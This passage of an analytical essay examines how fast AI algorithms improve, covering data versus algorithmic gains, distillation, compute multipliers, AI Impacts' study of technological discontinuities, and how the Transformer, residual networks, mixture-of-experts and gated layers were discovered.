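Millidge admits that without detailed evidence his case is "theoretically just vibes". Patel and Han's result agrees with his bet, but they tested a different mechanism, comparing ways of selecting web text, whereas he stresses text made for training. He still counts reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as a major algorithmic advance, and in 2025 he saw signs that architectural changes were becoming more important again.

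But better data can't explain all the older estimates. *Algorithmic progress in language models* measured loss on fixed texts. Better training data improves that loss only slightly, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Most of the 3-fold annual improvement estimated from those losses must therefore have another source, such as the scale-dependent changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified.

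Ho, at Epoch AI, finds Millidge's argument plausible but incomplete. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the later model would be about a million times more efficient. The differences between the two architectures are too small to plausibly explain that gain, which suggests that data played a large role. But some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress, so Ho isn't convinced that better data explains all of it.

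People also disagree about where to draw the line between data and algorithms. One reader of Byrnes's essay would count synthetic data as algorithmic progress, since a better algorithm produces it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go from games it played against itself. The reader added that practice problems for reinforcement learning were useless until somebody invented a way to train language models on them. But the method also needs the problems, and when two inputs work only in combination, there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

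Even when the categories are clear, outsiders may be unable to tell which one a gain belongs to. DeepMind's Gopher models, described in 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The reader who raised this case took it as evidence of a large gain without distillation or data aimed at the test. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books (2.1 terabytes against 0.1), and that unpublished know-how might also have contributed. Gopher was the older family, so the difference between laboratories outweighed two years of general progress. Whitfill identified the same problem in the fits to published models.

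### When a larger model supplies the training data

Distillation distorts the measurement more than other kinds of data do, as the catch-up estimates showed. Suppose a developer trains a large "teacher" model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then uses 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train a student that scores almost as well. A chart of each model's own training compute shows a 33-fold gain, although training the student raised the developer's total compute by 3 per cent.

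Epoch AI notes that the concept of effective compute partly breaks down for distilled models. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but it doesn't let a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP reach a higher one. Distilled models are hard to leave out of an estimate because companies don't always disclose their methods. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI distilled its reasoning model o3 in part from the larger GPT-4.5.

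The same reader who defended synthetic data also argued that distillation gives only a one-off gain, because once every company distils its small models, those models can improve only as fast as the large ones. Byrnes replied that better teachers can still lower the cost of running a model of fixed quality. For example, a 40-billion-parameter model distilled from a newer, better teacher may perform as well as a 100-billion-parameter model distilled from an older one. He thinks this is the main reason that cost falls about threefold a year. The reader largely accepted the point. But the gain continues only while companies keep training better teachers, which usually takes more compute.

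### Compute multipliers and the charge of double counting

Leading AI companies know far more about these gains than outside researchers do, but they publish little. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the gains briefly in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He uses the term "compute multiplier" for what amounts to a compute-equivalent gain measured in dollars. He says every leading company regularly finds these multipliers: small ones of about 1.2× frequently, medium ones of about 2× sometimes, and very large ones of about 10× once in a while.

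Amodei guessed that the total came to about 4× a year, up from the 1.68× in a paper his team published in 2020. The older figure corresponds to a doubling every 16 months, so it probably comes from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. At 4× a year, about eight small multipliers or two medium ones add up to a year of progress, and a very large one equals 20 months of progress. If Amodei's account is accurate, the modest steps that Christiano expects and the rare large ones that Yudkowsky expects both occur inside the same companies. But Amodei names few of the improvements and doesn't say how many there were of each size. He was also using the rate to argue that DeepSeek's cheap V3 model was in line with the trend and not a breakthrough.

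Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, doubts that better algorithms can account for a figure this high. In February 2026 he divided the improvements into five groups:

| Group | Examples | His estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture-of-experts, the Muon optimizer | Under 10× since 2018, apart from the Transformer and its correct balance of size and data |
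| Handling longer passages | Forms of attention that need less memory | Very important, but no figure |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | 3× to 20× on a fixed set-up, depending on how crude the starting point is; then a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation | Important, but no general figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Learning from human ratings, reasoning, images | Not measurable as efficiency |

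Seven years of improvement at 4× a year would multiply efficiency by about 16,000. Byrnes thinks Amodei's description implies a factor of at least 3,000, because three of the very large multipliers alone would give 1,000. He can't find that much improvement in the five groups without counting some gains twice.

For example, suppose a company runs its chips at 60 per cent of their peak speed. It then triples its number of chips, and the extra communication between them lowers utilisation to 40 per cent. After months of work, its engineers get it back to 60. The company now performs three times as many operations as before, but somebody who records 3× for compute and another 1.5× for algorithms, because utilisation rose from 40 to 60 per cent, will report a gain of 4.5×.

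Amodei's other example is a new chip that can do lower-precision arithmetic. Engineers adapt the training method to use it, and the cost falls by a factor of 1.3. He writes that new generations of hardware "have the same effect" as better ideas, but a price index for computing hardware already includes that saving. This doesn't matter for a general account of falling costs, but anyone who multiplies his 4× by separate estimates of growing compute or cheaper chips may count that saving twice.

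Published utilisation figures support the view that much of this engineering only keeps pace with growing clusters. In a comment written largely with an AI model's help, a reader of Byrnes's essay listed utilisation of 30 per cent for Nvidia's Megatron-LM in 2019, 46 per cent for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 38 to 43 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. The highest figure on the list is 55 per cent, so the figures vary by less than a factor of two over about six years.

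Other readers defended Amodei. One noted that he gave 4× as the current rate, not the rate for the whole period. If progress ran at 1.68× a year until 2020 and then sped up steadily to 4× by 2025, the total improvement since 2018 would be about 330×, far less than a constant 4× a year would give. Byrnes doubts that progress sped up so much, because the easiest improvements should have come first.

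Another reader assumed that compute multipliers include better data. If they do, and if they also include cheaper chips, the two accounts roughly agree. Cheaper hardware might contribute a factor of 6 over seven years and better data a factor of 5. Multiplied by Byrnes's 10× for learning algorithms, these give 300×. His 10× may also be too low. Readers listed many newer techniques that the ablation studies had not tested, and he raised his estimate from 3–5× to 10× partly in response.

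### What made GPT-2 about 600 times cheaper

Byrnes applied his categories to nanochat, Karpathy's low-cost training project. According to Karpathy's announcement, which Willison reproduces, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours. At $8 an hour per processor, the training cost about $43,000. By the end of January 2026, nanochat could beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, after about three hours on eight H100 chips, for about $73. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

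Byrnes suggests the following split. It is a guess, and he says he did not check it in detail.

| Source | Factor | Per year | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.29× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 1.26× | 25% |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.5× | 1.14× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 1.35× | 33% |
| Total | 600× | 2.5× | 100% |

Only the hardware factor is based on a measured trend, a rise of about 30 per cent a year in operations per dollar. Byrnes assigns a large factor to data because nanochat was trained on selected educational web pages, which suit CORE's tests of knowledge and reasoning better than the Reddit-linked pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

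Patel and Han later measured gains of 1.24× a year from recipes and 1.51× a year from text, which are fairly close to his guess. However, his split assumes that the two gains multiply, and Patel and Han found that they did not.

The nanoGPT speedrun cut compute nearly 14-fold on a fixed text, which suggests that learning algorithms play a larger role than Byrnes's factor of 5 implies. METR cites two estimates of the total gain since the original GPT-2. Whitfill estimates a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware, while Gundlach estimates that cost fell about 75-fold. Their estimates of the reduction in operations are much closer, at 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year, or between 27-fold and 41-fold over seven years. Byrnes's factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40, which is within that range, so his combined figure is plausible even if he attributes too much of it to data.

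Nanochat's later records show how much a change of data alone can shorten training. In early February 2026, a slightly different network size with lower-precision arithmetic cut the training time by a factor of 1.04, and a larger batch size cut it by 1.05. In March, Karpathy and a contributor switched to ClimbMix, a collection of text from Nvidia, and the time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a factor of 1.37. The switch required no new learning algorithm, but it relied on the work Nvidia's researchers had already put into choosing the text.

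## Checking the record for sudden jumps

Fitting a trend through hundreds of models assumes steady progress, so it can't show whether one discovery produced several years' worth of progress at once. A more direct check is to extend the earlier trend to the date of a discovery and measure how far ahead of the trend the discovery was. Researchers have done this for ships, bridges, explosives and software, so we can compare AlexNet and the Transformer with those cases.

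### Measuring a jump in years

A large study of this kind is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The group behind it studies the likely course of AI and wanted a base rate for abrupt progress. It kept adding cases until 2020, using roughly this procedure:

1. Find a technology that may have jumped, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin.
2. Choose a metric, such as the pounds of cotton one person can gin in a day, and collect the record values.
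3. Decide whether earlier progress was linear or exponential, and calculate its annual rate.
4. Divide the latest advance by that rate, then subtract the years since the previous record.

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. When a quantity grows by a percentage each year, as efficiency does, the calculation uses logarithms:

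jump in years = ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth factor) − years since the previous record

In a field where efficiency doubles every year, a 16-fold gain one year after the last record is a jump of three years.

The investigators recorded every jump of at least ten years and called those of a hundred years or more "large". They then judged whether each one clearly departed from a well-established trend, because a new point can easily miss a line drawn through scattered data. AI Impacts (2019) calculates the earlier rate from the first and last points of a period instead of fitting a line, so one odd value at either end can shift it. And because the last step subtracts the elapsed time, a field that makes no progress for a century and then suddenly returns to its earlier trend shows no jump.

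Ideally, a researcher would choose the metric before looking at any data. But many metrics have no usable history, so the investigators usually chose the metric and the data together, and those choices could create or hide a jump.

### Jumps in 38 technological trends

The investigation covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the heights of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years |
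|---|---|---|
| All jumps found | 88 | 39 |
| Jumps that clearly broke an established trend | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with any jump of this size | 20 | 15 |
| Trends with a clear jump of this size | 16 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the bottom right of the second row, because one event can affect several trends. On average, clear jumps of a century or more accounted for 14 per cent of a trend's total progress, or 38 per cent in the trends that had at least one such jump.

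The atomic bomb is the most extreme modern example of a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which AI Impacts counts as around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Yudkowsky has this kind of threshold in mind when he cites the chain reaction. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, so whether the bomb was a sudden jump depends on the metric.

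The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a different kind of jump. A modified bomber crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liners, which put the speed of carrying military cargo across the Atlantic 351 years ahead of trend. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that aircraft speeds had not jumped. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 was already about as fast as the record liner of 1909. If it had been able to fly far enough, it would have been only six years ahead. Planes got gradually faster for sixteen years before one could cross the ocean non-stop, so the transatlantic record showed all of that improvement at once.

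These counts overstate how often technologies jump. The group collected about 90 suggestions by asking for examples of abrupt change, offering a bounty for them and searching the web for pictures of graphs with sharp turns. It has yet to fully investigate about 50 of them. It therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Four of the ten largest events also come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic.

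The choice of trend can matter as much as the choice of case. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But naval ships had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

Christiano claims that large jumps are rare where many people are trying to improve the same measure, and the trends offer some support for this. Sixteen of them track a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and average 4.6 jumps each. Another six track how well a product does its main job and average 0.3, with no jumps of a century or more. This fits his claim, since developers presumably care more about the main job than about any one feature. But six trends is a very small sample, and Grace leaves the effect of effort as an open question.

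### Algorithms outside neural networks

Katja Grace's earlier report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), looked at software alone. It covers Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem), chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Better algorithms contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the total gain. Most improvements were incremental, and over periods of years they formed a fairly smooth curve.

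Chess programs gained about 50 Elo rating points a year for four decades, and around half of that came from hardware. Go programs improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap between players) a year for three decades. Programs for mixed integer programming, a family of optimisation problems, roughly doubled in speed every year.

In competitions between programs for satisfiability problems, performance rose by an average of only 5 to 15 per cent a year, with very different gains on individual problems. People who chose problems in hindsight found much faster progress, so Grace puts more trust in competitions and in tests planned before the results were known. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) gives the comparison with hardware "low confidence" and notes that it leaves out everything after 2013, which is nearly all of modern machine learning.

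It also leaves out AlphaGo. Astral Codex Ten calls AlphaGo a real discontinuity and chess engines a case of gradual improvement. A standard ranking of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contains no ten-year jump, and the largest outlier, in 2008, is about four years ahead. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano put the jump in Go at "more like a few years". He proposed plotting playing strength against research spending as well as time, to allow for DeepMind's larger budget. He expected that curve to look unremarkable, but admitted that he did not know the history in much detail and was mostly making a prediction.

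Researchers who study algorithms mathematically find much more abrupt progress. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. Each family contains methods that give exact solutions to the same problem, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. They counted a new method as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input, n.

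Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, mostly because a later method avoided the exponential growth in steps that had made the first one useless. One such problem is arranging n items in a search tree so that a computer can find them as quickly as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971, Donald Knuth found a method that takes about n³ steps, and Hu and Tucker found one that takes about n log n steps, which is still the best exact method by this measure.

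The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. The annual rates are therefore averages of one or two jumps over decades. Sherry and Thompson contrast these "large, but infrequent" steps with the smooth improvement of chips.

The size of a step depends on the size of the problem. A method that takes n log n steps instead of n² does about 100 times less work on a thousand items, but 50,000 times less on a million. The same history of discoveries therefore produces different rates of progress for different users:

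| Size of the problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

This is the classical counterpart of a scale-dependent innovation in neural networks.

The stepped pattern is partly a result of the counting rule, though. Sherry and Thompson leave out a change that makes a program twice as fast on every input, because it doesn't alter how the number of steps grows with n. They did reconstruct full step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65 per cent of the families, and found that hidden constant factors had not cancelled the gains. But those counts don't cover the tuning that programmers do afterwards. The progress Grace reports for chess and optimisation programs includes all of that tuning, which is one reason it looks smoother.

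Neural networks are more like Grace's programs than like the classical families, because nobody expects exact answers from them and people tune them constantly, as the nanoGPT speedrun shows. We therefore can't infer much from the classical families about how smooth progress in neural networks should be, though they are good evidence that no single rate of progress applies at every scale.

### Image recognition around 2012

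AlexNet is the obvious first test. From 2010, programs competed each year to label ImageNet photographs. The best error rate, again allowing five guesses, was 28.2 per cent in 2010, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* records, and just under 26 per cent in 2011. These programs relied on visual features that people had designed by hand. AlexNet, which learned its own features, got the error down to 16.4 per cent in 2012. (Manning's *The AlexNet Moment* gives 15 per cent, which makes little difference here.)

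The size of the jump depends on the scale used to measure error. Between 2010 and 2011 the error fell by about 2.4 percentage points. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points a year later. At the earlier rate that would have taken nearly four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. But each further point is harder to gain as errors become rare, so AI Impacts prefers to use the logarithm or the reciprocal of the error in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. On those scales the jump is four years and six years, respectively.

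All three figures are well short of ten years, but the earlier trend is based on only two results. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.2 per cent, the earlier rate would have been one point a year and AlexNet's jump would have been nearly ten years. A change of less than a point and a half in one competition result would have tripled the answer. The record is too short to show whether there was a ten-year jump.

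The change in pace is easier to see. The error rate fell by 8 or 9 per cent between 2010 and 2011. In the comparison by Hernandez and Brown, it fell from 20.9 per cent for AlexNet to 7.1 per cent for ResNet-50 about three years later, or nearly 30 per cent a year. (Their copy of AlexNet did worse than the competition entry.) Grace noticed something similar in other technologies. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change of pace, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for neural networks, the size of the jump in years of progress understates AlexNet's effect, most of which came from the faster progress afterwards.

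### Language models around 2017

The Transformer's effect is less visible in the published scores. One reader of the 2021 debate looked at the best results on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, and found roughly smooth progress from at least 2014, continuing at about the same rate through late 2017 and 2018, when the first Transformer language models came out. The reader acknowledged that progress might have been faster after 2017 than before, since the available scores went back only to about 2013.

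There is indeed no break in the record, but this is weak evidence about the Transformer, because the language-model data contain hardly any Transformers from before 2018. Penn Treebank also has only about a million words, so researchers who trained only on it had little use for larger networks, where the Transformer has its greatest advantage.

A chart of best scores also combines the effects of better methods and more training compute, and compute grew faster. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.83-fold, effective compute grows 11.6-fold. At that rate, a 77-fold gain equals 1.8 years of growth, and a 7.2-fold gain equals less than ten months. A jump of that size can easily go unnoticed among a few dozen uneven results spread over five years. Barnett's estimate that GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of trend on the same test shows how large a jump has to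 be before anyone remarks on it.

### How many years was the Transformer worth?

To test the Transformer as an algorithm, we have to exclude the growth in budgets by using compute-equivalent gains. In the ablation experiments, its advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets. Dividing the natural logarithm of 77, which is 4.34, by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor gives the number of years of growth that would equal this advantage.

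The growth factor is hard to choose. A 77-fold gain equals about four years of progress at 2.83-fold a year, the rate fitted to published models, and about six years at 2.1-fold a year, the average in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. It equals 50 years if the background consists only of the scale-invariant changes they tested, which add up to a 2.6-fold gain in eleven years.

The first two rates already include the Transformer, so they make any jump look small, and a jump measured with them can never come out longer than the period studied. Suppose a single discovery produced all the progress in an eleven-year period. Dividing its gain by the average rate for the period gives exactly eleven years, however large the gain was. Any other progress raises the average and brings the answer below eleven.

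AI Impacts' procedure avoids this problem by using only the rate before the jump. Nobody knows that rate well for language models, because few comparable models date from before 2017. The rate of 2.6-fold in eleven years can't replace it, because it includes some changes that came after the Transformer and leaves out every small improvement the team did not test.

Two other rates are more reasonable. One is 1.7-fold a year, the rate at which image recognition improved between 2012 and 2019 without Transformers. The other is 1.29-fold a year, which is the background rate if untested small steps account for all of the 6.5-fold shortfall of the reconstruction from the fitted trend. The table also gives results for two lower estimates of the Transformer's gain, 7.2-fold from the fit to published models and 23-fold from the 2017 translation results.

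| Background rate | Years for 7.2× | Years for 23× | Years for 77× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83× a year (Transformer included) | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 2.1× a year (Transformer included) | 2.7 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 1.7× a year (image recognition) | 3.7 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| 1.29× a year (small steps, tested and untested) | 7.7 | 12 | 17 |
| 1.09× a year (tested small steps only) | 23 | 36 | 50 |

A strict calculation would also subtract the time since the previous record, probably a year or less. At the two more reasonable rates, the Transformer equalled between 4 and 17 years of ordinary progress. This range includes the ten-year threshold but is far below a hundred years. The lower end fits Christiano's remark that the Transformer was significant but not a huge jump. The upper end would be a serious exception to steady progress, but it depends on an extrapolated gain.

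Ten years of progress is a strange threshold for a jump in a field that moves this fast. At 2.83-fold a year, a ten-year jump would be a 33,000-fold gain, but the same trend gives only a 22,000-fold gain for the whole period from 2014 to 2023. The test could not have found a jump that large in these data, so finding none is not evidence that progress was gradual.

Jumps can also be measured by their share of total progress. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer's 77-fold gain is about half of the 3,360-fold total in the reconstruction, while its share is a fifth in the fit to published models. In AI Impacts' collection, the trends with at least one clear jump of a century or more got 38 per cent of their progress from such jumps. The Transformer may therefore have supplied as large a share of its field's progress as those jumps did of theirs, though in its field that much progress normally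 takes a few years instead of centuries.

### Why the best score can rise smoothly while methods change abruptly

Turning a new idea into better performance takes time and money. Researchers have to hear of the method, write fast software for it, find good settings and collect enough data. Residual connections, for example, took about a year and a half to show up in the efficiency record for image recognition. During such delays, the best scores come from people still improving the old method.

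A new method may also begin by losing. Suppose an old method improves 1.2-fold a year, while a new one starts at a quarter of its level but doubles every year. The last column gives the jump at each new record, by AI Impacts' procedure:

| Year | Old method | New method | Record | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.20 | – |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0 |
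| 3 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 1.0 |

The new method replaces the old one completely, and annual growth rises from 20 to 100 per cent, yet no jump exceeds two years. When the new method first takes the record, it barely wins. Suppose instead that something keeps the new method out of the contest until year 5, as short range kept aeroplanes out of the transatlantic record. The record then goes straight from 2.07 to 8.00, a jump of 6.4 years. AlexNet may be a milder case, because networks of its general type go back at least to LeNet in 1998 but did not win at ImageNet until much later.

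Growing compute also smooths the record. If the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with scale, it reaches a factor in the hundreds only at compute budgets that developers took years to reach. Because those budgets rose fairly steadily, most of the benefit from this sudden invention would have arrived steadily too.

A smooth record doesn't show that the field could have done without the new method. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted lines, an LSTM trained with a typical 2023 amount of compute would only match a Transformer trained with roughly 365 times less. With training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, staying with LSTMs would have delayed the best scores by about four years, unless someone had found another replacement in the meantime.

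## Tracing how the main architectures were found

If nobody had invented the Transformer, someone might soon have found another replacement for the LSTM. To judge how likely that was, we have to look at how people actually made such discoveries. The original papers and the inventors' recollections help to answer four questions:

1. Which earlier ideas did the discovery use, and how new were they?
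2. Was anyone else close to it?
3. Did theory suggest the design, or did people find it by trying things?
4. How much compute did the experiments take?

If a discovery combined recent ideas and other researchers were close to making it, it would probably have come soon in any active field. Insight was probably scarce if nobody made the discovery for twenty years even though the ideas were old, the experiments needed few resources and the benefit would have been immediate.

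### From attention to the Transformer

In 2014, neural translation systems used two recurrent networks, which process text in order, as LSTMs do. The first compressed each sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and the second produced the translation from that list. Translations got much worse as sentences got longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio guessed that the fixed length was the bottleneck.

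Their network keeps one list of numbers, or vector, for every word of the original sentence. Before it writes each new word, it applies the operation now called attention, an average of these vectors weighted by relevance:

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

Here h_j is the vector for word j in the original, and α_ij is its weight when the network writes word i. The change raised the BLEU score, a standard measure that compares a machine's translation with a human one, from 17.8 to 26.8.

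Bahdanau and colleagues diagnosed a problem and then designed a remedy. Bahdanau was an intern in Montreal at the time, according to a note on their conference slides. The experiments took little compute. Each of the five networks ran for between 108 and 252 hours on a single graphics chip. Even at the chips' top speed, together they used at most about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly twice as much as Karpathy's first nanoGPT run.

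Other researchers were close to the same idea. In 2013, Alex Graves used similar weights to generate handwriting, but his could only move forward through the text, while a translator often has to reorder words. In October 2014, a month after the Montreal paper, DeepMind researchers published the Neural Turing Machine, a network that used weights of this kind to read from a memory. Facebook researchers published a memory network the same month, but theirs picked the single best-matching entry instead of taking an average.

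The Transformer kept attention but removed the recurrent network. Jakob Uszkoreit began working towards this at Google around 2014. In 2016 he and three colleagues published *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, which compared pairs of sentences using attention and simple networks that largely ignored word order. The method worked, and his colleagues left to use it in Google's products. Uszkoreit wanted to try something larger and had to recruit a new team. Several people who heard the idea doubted it, including his father, a computational linguist.

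*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) gives theoretical reasons for the design, mainly the short path between distant words and the ability to process all positions at once. It also uses a calculation to explain one small detail, the division of attention scores by √d, where d is the number of components in each vector. An attention score is computed by multiplying two vectors component by component and adding up the results. If the components are random with variance 1, the score has variance d, so longer vectors produce more extreme scores. The team suspected that extreme scores leave almost no error signal to learn from, so they divided the scores by √d.

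However, theory did not produce a network that beat LSTMs. The first version was only about as good as the best alternatives to them. Then Noam Shazeer, an experienced Google engineer, overheard colleagues discussing the project, joined it and rewrote the code. The team then spent weeks on rapid trial and error. At a panel hosted by NVIDIA, team member Llion Jones recalled that they had started removing parts to see how much worse the network would get, and that it got better.

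Most of the Transformer's other parts were recent. It uses byte-pair encoding to split words into fragments (2015), residual connections (December 2015) and layer normalization (July 2016). The newest was eleven months old when the paper appeared. That fits the idea that inventions come soon after their ingredients, although we can always find a recent ingredient by looking back from the finished design.

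Other teams were also trying to avoid step-by-step processing. Vaswani and colleagues list three designs that did so with convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions. The closest to the Transformer was ConvS2S, which Facebook published a month earlier. It already had attention in every layer of its decoder, residual connections and a way to encode position. Turning it into a Transformer still required replacing the convolutions with attention within each sentence, which other researchers had already tried in combination with recurrent networks. It therefore seems likely that someone else would have built something like the Transformer within a few years, though Uszkoreit's trouble finding collaborators suggests that the idea might not have been obvious.

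There is also a much older relative. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that a simplified form of attention is mathematically equivalent to a design from the early 1990s. Ordinary attention compares a query q with each key k_j, passes the scores through an exponential function, and uses the results to weight the values v_j. Without the exponential and the step that makes the weights add up to one, the output is

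Σ_j v_j (k_j · q) = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q

The bracket on the right is a table of weights that one network writes for another to use, as in the older design. But Schlag and colleagues proved the equivalence four years after the Transformer appeared, and standard Transformers keep the exponential. The result shows that a related idea had existed for 25 years before the Transformer, but it doesn't show that anyone could have turned that idea into a Transformer in 1992.

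### Highway networks and residual networks

In May 2015, Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced highway networks, in which each layer can let some of its input through unchanged:

y = T(x) × H(x) + (1 − T(x)) × x

H(x) is the layer's ordinary output, and T(x) is a trainable gate with values between 0 and 1. "Highway Networks" took its gates from the LSTM, where Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter had used them in 1997 to carry information across many time steps.

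The unchanged path is meant to preserve the error signal during training. As the signal travels back through the network, each layer multiplies it by some factor. If that factor is 0.8, only about one part in 70,000 survives 50 layers. A path that copies its input multiplies the signal by 1. Bahdanau and colleagues give the same explanation for the gated units in their translator.

In December 2015, Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft published residual networks, which have no gates:

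y = F(x) + x

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" started from the puzzling finding that a plain network with 56 layers had a higher error than one with 20, even on its own training data. The deeper network could have at least matched the shallower one by copying it and letting the extra layers pass their input through, but training failed to find that solution. Adding the input of each small group of layers to its output makes the solution easy to find, because the extra layers only have to learn to output zero. On ImageNet, this change cut a 34-layer network's error with a single guess from 28.5 to 25.0 per cent, and the team went on to train a network with 152 layers.

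The two teams published seven months apart, and He's team described highway networks as concurrent work. This is close to a simultaneous discovery, but the second version was simpler, and He's team said highway networks had not yet shown better accuracy at depths over 100 layers. The teams also had different explanations. He's team thought vanishing error signals were unlikely to be the problem in their plain networks, because those networks already used another method to keep the signals from vanishing. So people can reach nearly the same design from different theories, at least one of which may be wrong.

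The central idea was 18 years old. Researchers had used it across time steps but had little reason to use it across layers until AlexNet made deep image networks worth training. The operation counts in He's paper imply that training the 152-layer network also took a modest amount of compute, about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### Mixture-of-experts, from 1991 to large models

Mixture-of-experts took longer to become useful. In 1991, Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton trained several small networks alongside a gate that set how much weight each one received. Their training rule made the networks compete, so that each specialised in part of the task. They tested the method on telling vowels apart.

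If E_i(x) is the output of expert i and G_i(x) is its weight, the result is

y = Σ_i G_i(x) E_i(x)

The version for large models sets the weights on most experts to exactly zero, so the computer can skip those experts. Shazeer and colleagues did this in January 2017, five months before the Transformer. They put thousands of experts between LSTM layers and built networks with up to 137 billion parameters.

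Shazeer and colleagues explain why the idea had been hard to use before. Graphics chips are much better at arithmetic than at choosing between branches. Each expert sees only a fraction of the examples, so its batches are too small for the chip to work efficiently. Moving data between experts on different chips takes time. The gate also tends to keep selecting the same experts, which then get more training and become still better choices, so Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use. Finally, extra parameters help most with very large training sets, which earlier researchers mostly lacked.

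The 1991 paper therefore supplied only part of what the modern method needed, and the rest was engineering, larger clusters and more text. Vaswani and colleagues compared the 2017 system with the Transformer. It scored 26.0 on English-to-German translation with 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while their larger Transformer scored 28.4 with 2.3 × 10¹⁹. Google later combined the two, most simply in the Switch Transformer of 2021, which sends each token to a single expert.

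### A discovery without an explanation

In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) changed the part of each Transformer layer that processes tokens one at a time. The usual version multiplies the input by a matrix, applies a simple function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The gated version multiplies the input by two different matrices, applies the function to only one of the results, and multiplies the two together component by component before applying the final matrix. This needs three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer reduced the width of the inner layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters and operations the same.

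| Version | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|
| ReLU, the standard function | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.679 |
| Gated, with no function at all | 1.648 |
| Gated, with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 |
| Gated, with GELU (GEGLU) | 1.633 |

In 2020, Noam Shazeer tested five gated versions of the transformer's feed-forward layer, and all five beat the three ungated versions. He offered no explanation and credited the result to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood, and looks for an explanation in how gating affects the course of training.

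Shazeer built on gated linear units, which Yann Dauphin and colleagues had introduced in 2016 to help error signals pass through convolutional language models. But nobody predicted which variant would work best in a Transformer, and Shazeer found out by testing a short list of functions. A discovery like this depends less on understanding than on the ability to run the tests, which by one estimate took 14 times as much compute as all the experiments in the Transformer paper.

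### Do inventions arrive when their ingredients exist?

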